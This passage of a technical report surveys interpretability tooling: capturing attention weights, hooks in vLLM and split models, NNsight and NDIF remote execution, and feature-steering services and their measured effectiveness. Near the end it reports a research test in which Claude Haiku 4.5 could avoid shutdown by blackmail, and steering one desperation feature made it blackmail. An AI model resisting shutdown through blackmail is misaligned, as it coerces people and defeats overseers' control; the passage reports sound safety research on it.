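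Fast systems therefore use FlashAttention, which goes through the keys in small blocks. For each block, it computes the scores, adds their exponentials to a running total, mixes the block's values into a running result, and discards the scores. A token's true weight is the exponential of its score divided by the final total, which is available only after the last block, when the individual scores are already gone.

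FlashAttention doesn't store the table of attention weights, so libraries such as nnterp and TransformerLens switch to a slower form of attention that does. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) uses a more efficient method, a modified FlashAttention that keeps any token whose share of the running total is above a threshold. Because the total can only grow, a token's share can only fall, so the method never misses a token that ends up above the threshold. A final step removes the tokens that fell below it.

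The attention weights for each token add up to one, so at most 100 of them can be 1 per cent or higher. Saving only those weights cuts the list for 16,000 tokens from 256 million entries per head to at most 1.6 million. On Llama 3.1 8B, saving the weights this way made each token take 4.9 per cent longer, compared with 22.7 per cent for computing them again separately. However, researchers lose all the weights below 1 per cent.

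Reading a value can also change the model's output slightly. Graphics processors often run several operations as one "fused" step and keep the intermediate numbers at high precision. If a hook reads one of those numbers, the processor has to store it, which rounds it. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small Qwen model. Reading the residual stream, the values or the MLP left the output identical to the last bit. Reading queries and keys changed it in the usual 16-bit format, but not in a 32-bit one. The changes come from rounding, so they are probably harmless for most research, but a host could say which of its calls cause them.

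### Models split across many processors

The largest models don't fit on one processor. A common solution is tensor parallelism, in which each processor holds a slice of every large weight matrix and computes part of each result. The processors then add their parts together. If two processors compute 1.2 and −0.7 for the same entry of a vector, the activation is 0.5, but neither processor holds that number until they add their results. A hook that runs on one processor before this step returns only that processor's part, which means very little by itself.

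Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built a logit lens and a steering tool for models split in this way. They ran five models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen3 4B, 14B and 32B) on four graphics processors with 48 GB of memory each. An earlier logit-lens tool ran the model again for every layer. Theirs saves the newest token's vectors from each layer as the model writes, then turns them into token predictions at the end. For 1,500 tokens on the 70B model, the saved residual-stream vectors take up about 1.97 GB, or about 5.9 GB with attention and MLP outputs included. On the 8B model, the new tool produced 500 tokens in 20 seconds, while their own version of the earlier tool took 833 seconds, about 41 times as long. The five models averaged between 17 and 28.5 tokens a second, well below the top of the paper's advertised range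 of 20 to 100.

The method is sensible, but the numbers need checking. One table's caption contains a note to replace dummy values, and another table reports steering at layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Splitting the model didn't remove the naming problem, because Desai and colleagues still had to adjust the tool for each family's module names and normalisation.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the same problem on a much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire's engineers split the model across eight processors and read the residual stream just after the processors had combined their results, so they didn't have to assemble the vectors themselves. To keep the processors busy, the software joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long list and cuts long texts into chunks, so the engineers recorded where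 each token came from and sorted the activations afterwards. Each group of eight processors handled 14,000 tokens a second. At that rate, ten groups can collect activations for three billion tokens, enough to train a sparse autoencoder, in about six hours.

### Internals access inside fast inference engines

Goodfire modified an inference engine, a program designed to run a model for many users at once. The best-known open engines are vLLM and SGLang. A host would want to use an engine like these, but their speed depends partly on CUDA graphs, which are recordings of all the steps a graphics processor takes to produce a token. The engine replays the recording without returning to the main Python program, so an ordinary PyTorch hook, which is a Python function, never runs. Turning off the recording makes hooks work again but slows the model down.

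Blum and colleagues measured how much steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B slows the model down. Compared with plain vLLM, the time between tokens rose by 154 per cent with NNsight, 443 per cent with TransformerLens, and 1.2 per cent with OrigaMI, which puts the steering step into the recording.

Several other projects added internals access to vLLM in 2026. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) describes a feature that is now part of vLLM. Some small models speed up a large one by predicting its next tokens, and they need its residual stream as input. The feature sets up a fake small model that only saves this input. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin published on a British government GitHub account, reads and steers the residual stream. Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, which copies activations into a separate memory buffer so that the model doesn't have to wait. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang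 and colleagues, 2026) presents a plugin from IBM that can also capture queries and keys.

| Tool | What it can read | Can it change activations? | How the researcher names the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own feature | Residual stream, prompt tokens only | No | Layer number |
| *vLLM-Lens* | Residual stream | Yes | Layer number |
| vLLM Hook (Ko and colleagues) | Residual stream, queries, keys | Yes, by steering | A settings file for each model and task |
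| DMI-Lib (Yu and colleagues) | Most activations, but not attention weights | No | A line added to the model's code |
| OrigaMI (Blum and colleagues) | Eight kinds of place in each layer, and larger attention weights | Yes | Layer number and name of the place |

The reported slowdowns are small. DMI-Lib slowed batch jobs by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent, and nine test applications in OrigaMI reduced the number of tokens processed per second by an average of 1.8 per cent. vLLM-Lens was about 20 per cent slower than plain vLLM when it read one layer. Each tool's developers measured these figures on different hardware and tasks, so the figures don't show which tool is fastest. Differences in speed may not last, either. In the vLLM-Lens tests, the tool was 10.6 times as fast as the current vLLM version of NNsight, but it was level with a newer version on one processor and 1.9 times as fast on four.

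Model size is no longer much of an obstacle to reading the residual stream. vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on 16 processors. Frontier developers would therefore have little basis for calling such access technically impractical.

Combining convenient names with broad access is harder. The two tools that need only a layer number are limited to the residual stream. OrigaMI gives access to many more places in a model under standard names, but someone has to position its hooks by hand for each new architecture, which only the developer could do for a closed model.

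### What a closed developer would have to disclose

An adapter for an open model relies on facts that anyone can look up in its published code. With a closed model, the developer would have to write the adapter, and it could keep the code private. A request on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, for money to build the new TransformerLens already mentioned use in "closed environments" where the models aren't on Hugging Face. Researchers would still need some facts about the model to interpret the results, and how many depends on the calls they use:

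| What the researcher wants to do | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Probe or steer the residual stream | How many layers there are, where in the layer the reading takes place, how the model splits text into tokens |
| Use the logit lens | The vocabulary, and whether the host applies the final normalisation |
| Patch attention heads | Which layers have attention, how many heads they have, which heads share keys and values |
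| Study experts | How many experts each layer has, and which ones the router chose |

The first row reveals little about a model's design. A developer that returned residual-stream vectors would reveal their length anyway, since researchers could count the numbers. The developer could hide the length by keeping the vectors on its own machines and returning only probe scores. It could also hide the number of layers by giving depth as a fraction, so that a researcher would ask for the layer halfway through the model, but this would make the experiment harder to repeat exactly. The last two rows reveal much more about the design, and companies often treat such details as secrets.

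Outsiders also couldn't check the adapter themselves. TransformerLens compares its outputs with the Hugging Face version of each model, but a closed model has no public version, so the host would have to run the tests and publish the results. The checks in nnterp would be a reasonable start, and the residual stream allows a stricter one. The residual stream is a running sum, so the starting vector plus everything the attention blocks and MLPs have added should equal the vector the host returns, apart from small rounding errors. If the host had mislabelled a component or read it before the processors combined their results, the sum would usually be wrong. The host could publish the size of the error for each layer without revealing the vectors.

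## How do NNsight and NDIF run experiments on a remote model?

NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that runs NNsight experiments on large open-weight models. A team led by David Bau at Northeastern University develops both. Together they already do for open models much of what a shared interface would do for closed ones. A researcher writes an experiment on her laptop, sends it to NDIF to run on a model she couldn't run herself, and gets back only the values she asked for.

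### One experiment, line by line

The code below repeats the experiment in which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues changed Llama's continuation from "truth" to "lie". It uses the syntax of NNsight 0.8.4, released in November 2026.

```python
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

CONFIG.set_default_api_key("her-own-key")
llama = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with llama.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
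    neurons = llama.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input
    neurons[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    token = llama.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()

print(llama.tokenizer.decode(token))
```

- The `import` line loads the two parts of NNsight that the experiment needs.
- `CONFIG.set_default_api_key` stores the key that identifies her to NDIF.
- `TransformersModel` builds a skeleton of Llama on her laptop. The skeleton has the name of every module and the shape of every matrix but no weights, so it takes up almost no memory.
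- `with llama.trace` opens a tracing context, a block of code that NNsight captures for later. The setting `remote=True` sends the block to NDIF. Without it, the same code would run on her own machine.
- `neurons` refers to the 14,336 neuron values in one layer's MLP, just before the matrix `down_proj` compresses them to 4,096 numbers.
- The next line sets three of those neurons to 10 at the last token, which Python writes as `-1`.
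- `token` is the number of the highest-scoring next token. The call to `.save()` marks it for return, and NDIF discards everything else.
- `print` runs on the laptop after the result arrives and turns the number into text.

The code picks the top token inside the block, so the server returns a single number. If she had saved all the logits for this five-token prompt, she would have downloaded about 640,000 numbers.

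### The intervention graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the original system around the intervention graph, a record of an experiment's operations that a server can run inside a model's own computation. When Python reached the line that sets neurons to 10, the model hadn't run, so there were no neurons to set. NNsight supplied a placeholder instead, and the placeholder recorded each operation that the code applied to it. At the end of the block, NNsight had a list of operations and had executed none of them. In simplified form, the list for this experiment is:

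```
1  read    the input of down_proj in layer 16
2  set     three neurons of (1) to 10 at the last token
3  read    the model's logits
4  select  the last token's row of (3)
5  argmax  of (4)
6  save    (5)
```

The paper describes the model's own computation as a graph C = (V, A, E), in which V is the set of values, A the set of operations, and E the arrows between them. The experiment is a second graph with its own values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of arrows connect it to the model:

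getters ⊆ V × A′ (a value from the model enters an operation in the experiment)

setters ⊆ V′ × A (a value from the experiment enters an operation in the model)

The combined graph must not contain a loop. In a single run, a researcher can use layer 10's value to change layer 20's, but not the reverse, because layer 20's value already depends on layer 10's.

To run the graph, the server attaches hooks to the modules that appear in it and starts the model. When the model reaches `down_proj` in layer 16, the server carries out steps 1 and 2, and the model continues with the changed neurons. The server carries out steps 3 to 6 once the model has computed the logits. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this process interleaving. The server deletes each intermediate value as soon as no remaining step needs it, and removes the hooks at the end. For experiments that use gradients, the server also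 adds hooks to the backward pass, which runs from the output towards the earlier layers, so that the researcher can read or change gradients there.

NNsight saved the graph as JSON, a plain-text format that many programming languages can read. Researchers could therefore store an experiment, track changes to it and share it with another group without the code that runs the model.

### From the laptop to the server and back

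NDIF's front-end server puts each request in a queue for the requested model. When the experiment finishes, the server stores the saved values and notifies the laptop, which downloads them. In early 2026, NDIF (2026) added a live display that shows whether a job is waiting or running.

For a model split across several processors, such as Llama 3.1 405B, NDIF sends the whole experiment to all of them. When the experiment needs an activation, the processors exchange their pieces until each has the complete value. They apply the researcher's operations, split the result again and continue running the model. One processor returns the saved values. The researcher can therefore write the same code for a split model as for a small one, and she never receives just one processor's fragment of a value. This requires extra communication between processors wherever she reads or changes a value.

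Some experiments, such as activation patching between two prompts, need more than one run. A researcher can bundle these runs into one request, which NNsight's guide calls a session. Later runs can use values from earlier ones without a download, and the request waits in the queue only once. This partly solves the problem of exploring a model whose activations are too large to download. But the researcher has to plan the whole session before seeing any results, unless she writes code that chooses the next step.

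### Current releases send code instead of a graph

Earlier versions of NNsight recorded operations on placeholders called proxies. In June 2025, NDIF announced version 0.5, which had "no more proxies" and could run any code inside a tracing context. NNsight now extracts the text of that code, compiles it into a function and runs it in a separate thread, which can pause while the rest of the program continues. When the code reaches an `.input` or `.output`, the thread waits until the model has computed that value, then continues with the actual value.

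A remote request therefore has to carry the function itself. The 0.5 releases before 0.5.16 sent it as bytecode, the compiled form of a Python program, which differs between Python versions. In January, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed the format to readable source code for version 0.5.16, so a laptop with Python 3.10 can now work with a server that runs 3.11. The published description of version 0.8.4, in which ordinary Python runs alongside the model, fits this design.

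This lets researchers write an `if` statement that depends on an activation, for example to steer the model only when a cheating signal exceeds some threshold. That wasn't possible during recording because there was no number to compare with the threshold. Researchers can also print values while the experiment runs, and the server sends the printed text back. They can attach their own helper modules to a request as well.

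The new design requires code to read layers in the order the model runs them. Code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because the model has already passed layer 2 by the time the thread tries to read it. The graph allowed either order because the server sorted the operations by module.

The current format is better for researchers, but the JSON graph was closer to a standard that several companies with different software could support. In principle, any host that implemented the listed operations could run a graph, even if it didn't use PyTorch. Source code needs Python and compatible versions of the same libraries. Mismatched packages can break an experiment, so version 0.5.16 added a function that compares the packages on a researcher's laptop with those on NDIF.

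### Keeping users and their code apart

NDIF loads one copy of a model and lets many people use it, so one person's changes must not affect another's results. The temporary hooks prevent most of this interference, because an experiment's changes to activations last only for its own run. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, users also work on a copy of the parameters and can't alter the originals.

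That system also ran requests one after another, which kept their activations separate but made users wait. In a load test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 simultaneous users, each requesting the output of a random layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. They planned to reduce the wait by running several users' prompts as one batch and giving each experiment access only to its own rows. NNsight already batches several prompts this way within a single experiment.

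Protecting the host from its users is harder, especially since NNsight moved from graphs to code. The original NNsight supported 217 basic PyTorch operations on tensors (the arrays of numbers that models compute with). A host could check every step in a graph against a list of permitted operations before running any of them. It can't do the same with an arbitrary Python program, which might open files, contact other computers or construct new code as it runs.

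Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had made this criticism of Garçon, a system that Anthropic built for its own researchers and described in 2021. Garçon also gives remote access to the internals of large models. Its users run arbitrary code, so the paper called it unsafe for several of them to share a model, and each needs a separate copy. By that argument, NDIF now needs some other barrier around its users' code. The remote execution section of NNsight's guide doesn't describe one, though NDIF may have protections that the guide leaves out.

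Nobody needs to steal the weights of an open-weight model, so the main dangers are that someone could damage the service, waste its processors' time or read other people's experiments. With a closed model, a visitor's code might run in the same process as the secret weights and could read them, because threads in one process share memory. The developer could instead run that code in a separate, locked-down process without network access and pass it only the activations it requests, though these would have to be copied. The developer could also accept only graphs made from a short list of operations. This would rule out some experiments but make the rest much easier to check, so the graph format that NNsight abandoned may suit closed models better than its replacement.

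### Evidence from the ICLR 2025 paper

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented the system at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. To show that researchers needed it, they surveyed which models interpretability papers studied. They began with 411 works cited in a review of the field and removed surveys, tutorials, papers from before 2019 and papers without experiments on open-weight transformers. For each of the 184 remaining papers, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25 per cent.

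Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that scored below 40 per cent, although far better open models were available for much of that time. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The survey clearly shows the gap but doesn't establish its cause. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that hardware and engineering problems partly explain it, which is plausible for models that need a terabyte of memory. But researchers also choose small models because they are cheap, quick and familiar, and a free service would remove only some of those reasons.

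The paper then compared NDIF with a university-style cluster, on which the researcher has to load the model herself. The test was activation patching on 32 sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. The cluster node had four H100 processors. These are some of the average times in seconds:

| Model | Cluster, set-up | Cluster, one experiment | NDIF, set-up | NDIF, one experiment |
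|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

The first result from the 70B model took about 46 seconds on the cluster and 3 seconds through NDIF. Almost all of that difference is set-up time, which is needed only once. In the paper's own figures, each experiment takes longer through NDIF at every model size because of communication with the laptop, although the paper says that NDIF improves running times for models of three billion parameters or more. On the 70B model, the total times would be equal after about 114 experiments. NDIF mainly helps researchers who don't have four H100s.

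Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. They ran private copies of both on the same single-processor server, connected to the user's machine at about 60 megabytes a second. The two performed about equally on inference without interventions.

For activation patching, NDIF was much faster than Petals. Petals can't run interventions on the server, so it sends the activations to the researcher's machine, where her code changes them and sends them back. With 32 prompts of 20 tokens each and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, one layer's activations come to about 10 megabytes, and the round trip at that speed takes about a third of a second. NDIF can send back just the final score. The result supports sending the experiment to the model, though Petals was mainly designed for plain inference and the test used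 only one small server. Petals also keeps the researcher's code off other people's computers, an advantage that the timings don't measure.

### NDIF's models, users and limits in 2026

According to NDIF, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the service, and the University of Illinois provides the computing capacity through its Delta supercomputer. In mid-2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed one machine with eight H200 processors and six machines with four older A40s each. It showed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready, and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm".

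The largest models can't all stay loaded because they don't fit in memory together. The machine's eight H200s have about 1,128 GB in total. Llama 405B takes up 810 GB at two bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek R1 takes up about 671 GB at one byte, so the machine can hold either but not both. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it would fit only in compressed form.

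NDIF has tried to offer a wider choice of models. In September 2025 it invited researchers to test "hot-swapping", in which a user asks the service to load a model from Hugging Face. By April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertised models on demand, including checkpoints (snapshots from different stages of training). It also listed an image generator and gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. But the largest models on these lists date from 2024 and January 2025. NDIF has narrowed the gap its founders measured, but its standard selection is well behind the best open models of late 2026.

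NDIF is free, but *The Fabric*, published by NDIF, says that its computing resources are for education and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, the documentation for lmprobe, another tool that can send work to NDIF, gives a stricter condition that users must be based in the US. Anyone can use the NNsight library on their own hardware. For models with restricted downloads, such as Llama, NDIF relies on Hugging Face to check permission, because users have to fetch the model's skeleton from there before sending a request. A closed model would need its own system of accounts.

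NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NNsight or the service, and over 1,200 members in its online community. The paper count includes work that researchers did entirely on their own machines, so it is a poor measure of demand for remote access. NDIF hosted 8B and 70B versions of DeepSeek R1 for ARBOR, an open collaboration on how reasoning models work that Bau's and Martin Wattenberg's laboratories launched in February 2025. In July 2025, NDIF published a tutorial that reproduces the main figures of the 2025 paper *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

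The service has also begun to reach people who don't write this kind of code. Its Workbench, which opened for public testing in October 2025, lets users run experiments on models as large as Llama 405B from a web browser. *NDIF*, a 2026 abstract for neuroscientists, compares interventions on a model to studies of brain lesions. It lists nnterp, Dumas's layer of standard names, as one of NDIF's three core tools, so the project now has at least a partial solution to the naming problem.

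### The proposal to closed-model developers

NDIF's founders wanted it to serve closed models as well. In a three-page memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) presented the NSF service as a pilot for a wider network. Developers would keep the weights but let outsiders use NNsight to read activations, compute gradients, intervene and fine-tune. Several organisations could host the models, including some with no stake in the competition between developers.

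Bau argues that companies can test only for the problems they anticipate. Closed models keep most scientists from looking for other problems, while a developer that publishes its weights can't withdraw them if something goes wrong. A common interface would let many groups share tools and search for unexpected problems, and the host could still update or remove a model. But updating or removing models could conflict with researchers' need for stable versions.

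The memo also proposes limiting how much data can leave the service, as a technical protection against theft. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 TB. If the host capped downloads at 10 GB a day across all users, someone who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to copy the weights, which should give the host time to notice. A daily limit of 10 GB would be enough for about 2,400 of the earlier comparisons between honest and cheating code, at 4.1 MB each, but only two sparse autoencoders, at 4 GB each. The host would also have to count printed text toward the limit, because it leaves the server by a different route from saved values.

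Researchers could prepare experiments without seeing any weights. In the memo's diagram, the laptop simulates a huge model's steps without any data. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post by the NNsight team on PyTorch's developer forum, explains that NNsight does this with fake tensors, which have a shape and a number format but no values. If a researcher tried to add a steering vector of 4,096 numbers to a residual stream of 16,384, the simulation would report the mismatch before she sent anything. Current releases still offer this check as `scan`.

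The simulation produces no output to judge, so a researcher can't use it to check whether she has picked a useful layer or steered the model too strongly. To check this, NDIF recommends developing a method on a small model and then running the same code on a large one. Unlike a skeleton, Casper and colleagues' mock model would give auditors something to test.

A skeleton would also reveal much of a closed model's design, because it contains the full tree of modules and the shape of each matrix. Bau's memo covers how to protect the weights but not how to hide the architecture. The switch to sending code may help, because the laptop no longer has to work out a graph in advance. A developer could publish a few standard names, such as the residual stream at each depth, and check the shapes on its own server.

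A developer could try this on its own machines, without handing its model to Northeastern or the NSF, because the server software is public and NDIF provides instructions for running a private copy. The developer would have to adapt the software to its in-house code, which may be a large job if the model doesn't run in PyTorch.

No frontier developer has publicly taken up the offer. The only model from a closed company on NDIF's published lists is gpt-oss-20B, which anyone can download. In March 2025, *AI Action Plan RFI* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) asked the United States government to establish "uniform computational transparency in AI" and gave NDIF as an example of how to provide it without copying parameters. Bau's co-authors included Tom McGrath of Goodfire and Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce. Goodfire and Transluce both joined OpenAI's programme of embedded assessments in November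 2026, under agreements with OpenAI alone rather than through a common interface.

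## What do feature-steering services offer?

A researcher who uses NNsight has to work out which neurons or directions to change. The host of a feature-steering service does that search in advance and publishes a list of labelled features for a model. The user picks a feature, sets its strength and reads the steered reply. She doesn't need to know the names of the model's modules, but in the simplest version of the service she can steer only with features on the list.

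### From a label to an edit

The host first trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer, which produces a dictionary of unnamed directions. For each direction, the host collects the passages that activate it most, sometimes along with the tokens it makes more likely, and has a language model write a short label from them. When a user searches for "bridges", the service searches these labels.

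Once she has chosen a feature, the server uses its direction d as a steering vector on that layer's residual stream h:

h′ = h + s · d

The strength s can be negative, which pushes the model away from the concept. Some systems clamp the feature instead, which means holding its activation at a fixed value c. If the activation would otherwise have been f, this amounts to:

h′ = h + (c − f) · d

Clamping therefore makes a large change where the feature is inactive and a small one where its activation is already close to c.

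Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' features, gives a sample request in its *Steering* documentation. The request sends the prompt "The most iconic structure on Earth is" to Gemma 2 2B and selects feature 3124 from a dictionary of about 16,000 features at layer 20. It sets a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4, so s is 38.5 × 4 = 154. If one entry of the residual stream is 2.0 and the matching entry of d is 0.03, the new entry is 2.0 + 154 × 0.03 = 6.62. The server does the same for every other entry and returns both the ordinary and the steered continuations.

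Adding the vector is only the default. Neuronpedia offers two other methods, and the same strength does something different in each. Suppose the residual stream had just two numbers, h = (3, 4), the feature's direction were d = (1, 0), and the user set the strength to 2:

| Method | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple additive | Adds 2 × d | (5, 4) |
| Orthogonal decomposition | Multiplies the part of h along d by 2 | (6, 4) |
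| Projection cap | Stops the part of h along d from going above 2 | (2, 4) |

### Ember, Neuronpedia and Anthropic's beta

Goodfire launched Ember, a commercial steering API, at the end of 2024. Goodfire offered two open-weight models on it, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and named Apollo Research among its early users. Its guide for new users, Goodfire's *Quickstart*, describes these main calls:

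- Feature search finds features by their labels, and contrastive search finds features that distinguish two sets of examples.
- Auto Steer takes a description such as "be funny" and chooses the features and strengths itself.
- Conditional edits apply only when another feature is active. A user could make the model funnier whenever it talked like a pirate, or stop the reply if the pirate features went above 0.75.
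- The inspect call lists the features active in a conversation or at a single token, and another call exports their activations for use in a classifier.

Users could save a set of edits as JSON and attach it to a chat request in OpenAI's format. This would be convenient for a shared interface because existing programs would need only one extra field. But the saved edits referred to entries in Goodfire's own dictionary and could not be interpreted without it.

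Goodfire also removed features associated with dangerous content and malicious behaviour from the list, although someone studying deception or cheating might have wanted those features. In *Our approach to safety*, the company invited safety researchers to request access to them by email.

Neither the launch post nor the quickstart gives a price. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to an older post, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, that its "SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated". It gave no reason. Neuronpedia still hosts a copy of Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B.

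Neuronpedia is still running. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, and its supporters include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Neuronpedia dates its API to March 2024, months before Goodfire advertised Ember as the first hosted API of this kind. The site now lists about 40 open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and lets users search more than 50 million features and vectors. The feature dictionaries come from Google DeepMind, Alibaba, OpenAI, academic groups and individual researchers. Users can steer only the models for which the site has enabled inference, up to 240 times an hour. They can also upload their own vectors, and Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers bulk downloads of some dictionaries' data.

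Anthropic is the only frontier developer of the three. In May 2024, it released a demonstration called Golden Gate Claude. TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude* describes how Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude 3 Sonnet brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Anthropic then invited developers to apply for a Beta Steering API. On the sign-up form, it offered access to "a subset of Claude's internal features", with documentation and example code. Applicants had to agree not to use the API in products or to bypass Claude's ethical training, and Anthropic could monitor their use and withdraw access at any time.

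| Service | Models | Features on offer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | Two Llama models | Goodfire's dictionaries, with harmful features removed | Deprecated in February 2026, no reason given |
| Neuronpedia | Many open-weight models | Public dictionaries and users' own vectors | Running |
| Anthropic's beta | Claude | A subset that Anthropic chose | Unclear |

### How well steering works

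Anthropic tested its own method on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Its researchers steered with 29 features related to social bias and politics, each at strengths from −20 to 20, and ran tests of knowledge and bias. The model's knowledge scores held up for all 29 features between −5 and 5 but fell sharply beyond that range.

Within the safe range, steering changed the model's answers, but often not as the feature labels suggested. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, as expected, but it also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent. A feature that was supposed to be about immigration raised them by only 3.9 per cent. The best-performing feature, "multiple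 perspectives", cut age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent, although the overall bias score fell by only about 3 per cent.

Anthropic had picked the features based on the text that activated them, but steering with a feature that is active on discussions of bias does not necessarily reduce bias. In a small comparison, its researchers also found that ordinary prompting was about as precise as steering.

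Later comparisons favoured prompting more clearly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford benchmark, tested steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with concepts taken from the labels of published features. An AI judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points each for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency, and a zero on any of these made the overall score zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.239 for steering vectors made by subtracting average activations, as in the reward-hacking recipe, and 0.165 for sparse-autoencoder features.

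*Mind the Coherence Gap*, an outside test of Ember, compared Auto Steer with adding an instruction to the prompt, using 10 goals and 30 prompts for each. Auto Steer lowered the coherence of the replies by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale and changed the model's behaviour less than the instruction did. When the goal was creativity, one story about a magical forest began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas". Using both methods together changed behaviour the most, but the replies were still less coherent. The numbers are rough because the test was a one-week project from January 2025 and Goodfire updated its software afterwards.

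Safety uses face the same trade-off. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports clamping features to make Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests. The models did worse at factual recall and reasoning as the defence grew stronger. Part of the damage may come from passing the autoencoder's rewritten vector on to the rest of the model. That vector lacks whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, unless the server adds it back. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a study of steering against stereotypes, found that in fine-tuned models steering mostly suppressed unrelated outputs instead of the stereotypes.

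A result in the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) helps to explain these failures. Two features both appeared to represent "green". They were active on similar text and made similar tokens more likely. When researchers asked Claude for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features about colour codes in software, and suppressing it changed Claude's answer when researchers asked for the code for green.

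The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one from 0 for first to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given the passages that activated each feature most, which are the usual basis for a label. Adding the tokens each feature promoted and the later features it fed into improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. But the result suggests that some of the poor scores for steering come from choosing the wrong feature, and that users can easily make this mistake when a service offers only labels.

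Prompting is therefore usually the better way to control a model. Researchers also use steering to test whether an internal pattern causes a behaviour, and a prompt can't isolate one pattern in that way. The same edition describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Researchers turned up several features related to desperation, and only one of them led the model to blackmail. But strong steering may put the model into an internal state that it would never reach on its own, so the experiment shows what the feature can do more clearly than what it normally does.

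### Why a feature dictionary is hard to standardise

A feature number such as 3124 has meaning only within one dictionary, for one layer of one model. As with any steering vector, a researcher can't simply copy the direction to another model, and matching features between models is itself a research problem. When a developer releases a new model, the host has to train and label a new dictionary.

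Two teams could also train dictionaries on the same layer of the same model and get different features. A larger dictionary may split one feature for dogs into several for breeds. A general feature may fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead, so a feature for European cities may stay inactive on "Paris". Barez and colleagues list both among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that change with the random numbers used to start training. If two companies each offered a "deception" feature, a researcher couldn't assume that they had found the same thing in their models, or that either had found all of it.

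The strengths don't match either. Anthropic's usable range ended at 5, Neuronpedia's sample request uses 154, and an example in Ember's quickstart uses 0.5.

A standard could avoid most of these problems by specifying the edit and leaving the choice of dictionary open. Neuronpedia's format for uploaded vectors already records the model, the layer, a default strength and the exact place to apply the vector, such as the residual stream just before the layer. If the format also recorded the method and the choice of tokens, another host of the same model could repeat the edit. A feature number would then be shorthand for a vector that anyone could download. This would be harder with a closed model, where the developer might publish the labels but keep the vectors secret. Researchers would then have only the labels, which are the least reliable part of the dictionary.

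A trained dictionary may also prove unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay, Cammarata disputes the common view that individual neurons are too mixed up to interpret. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3 32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. These percentages depend on how broadly he defines a job, and he calls his view a working hypothesis. Neurons come with the model, so every researcher would refer to the same units, although someone would still have to label them.

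### Interfaces that answer in words

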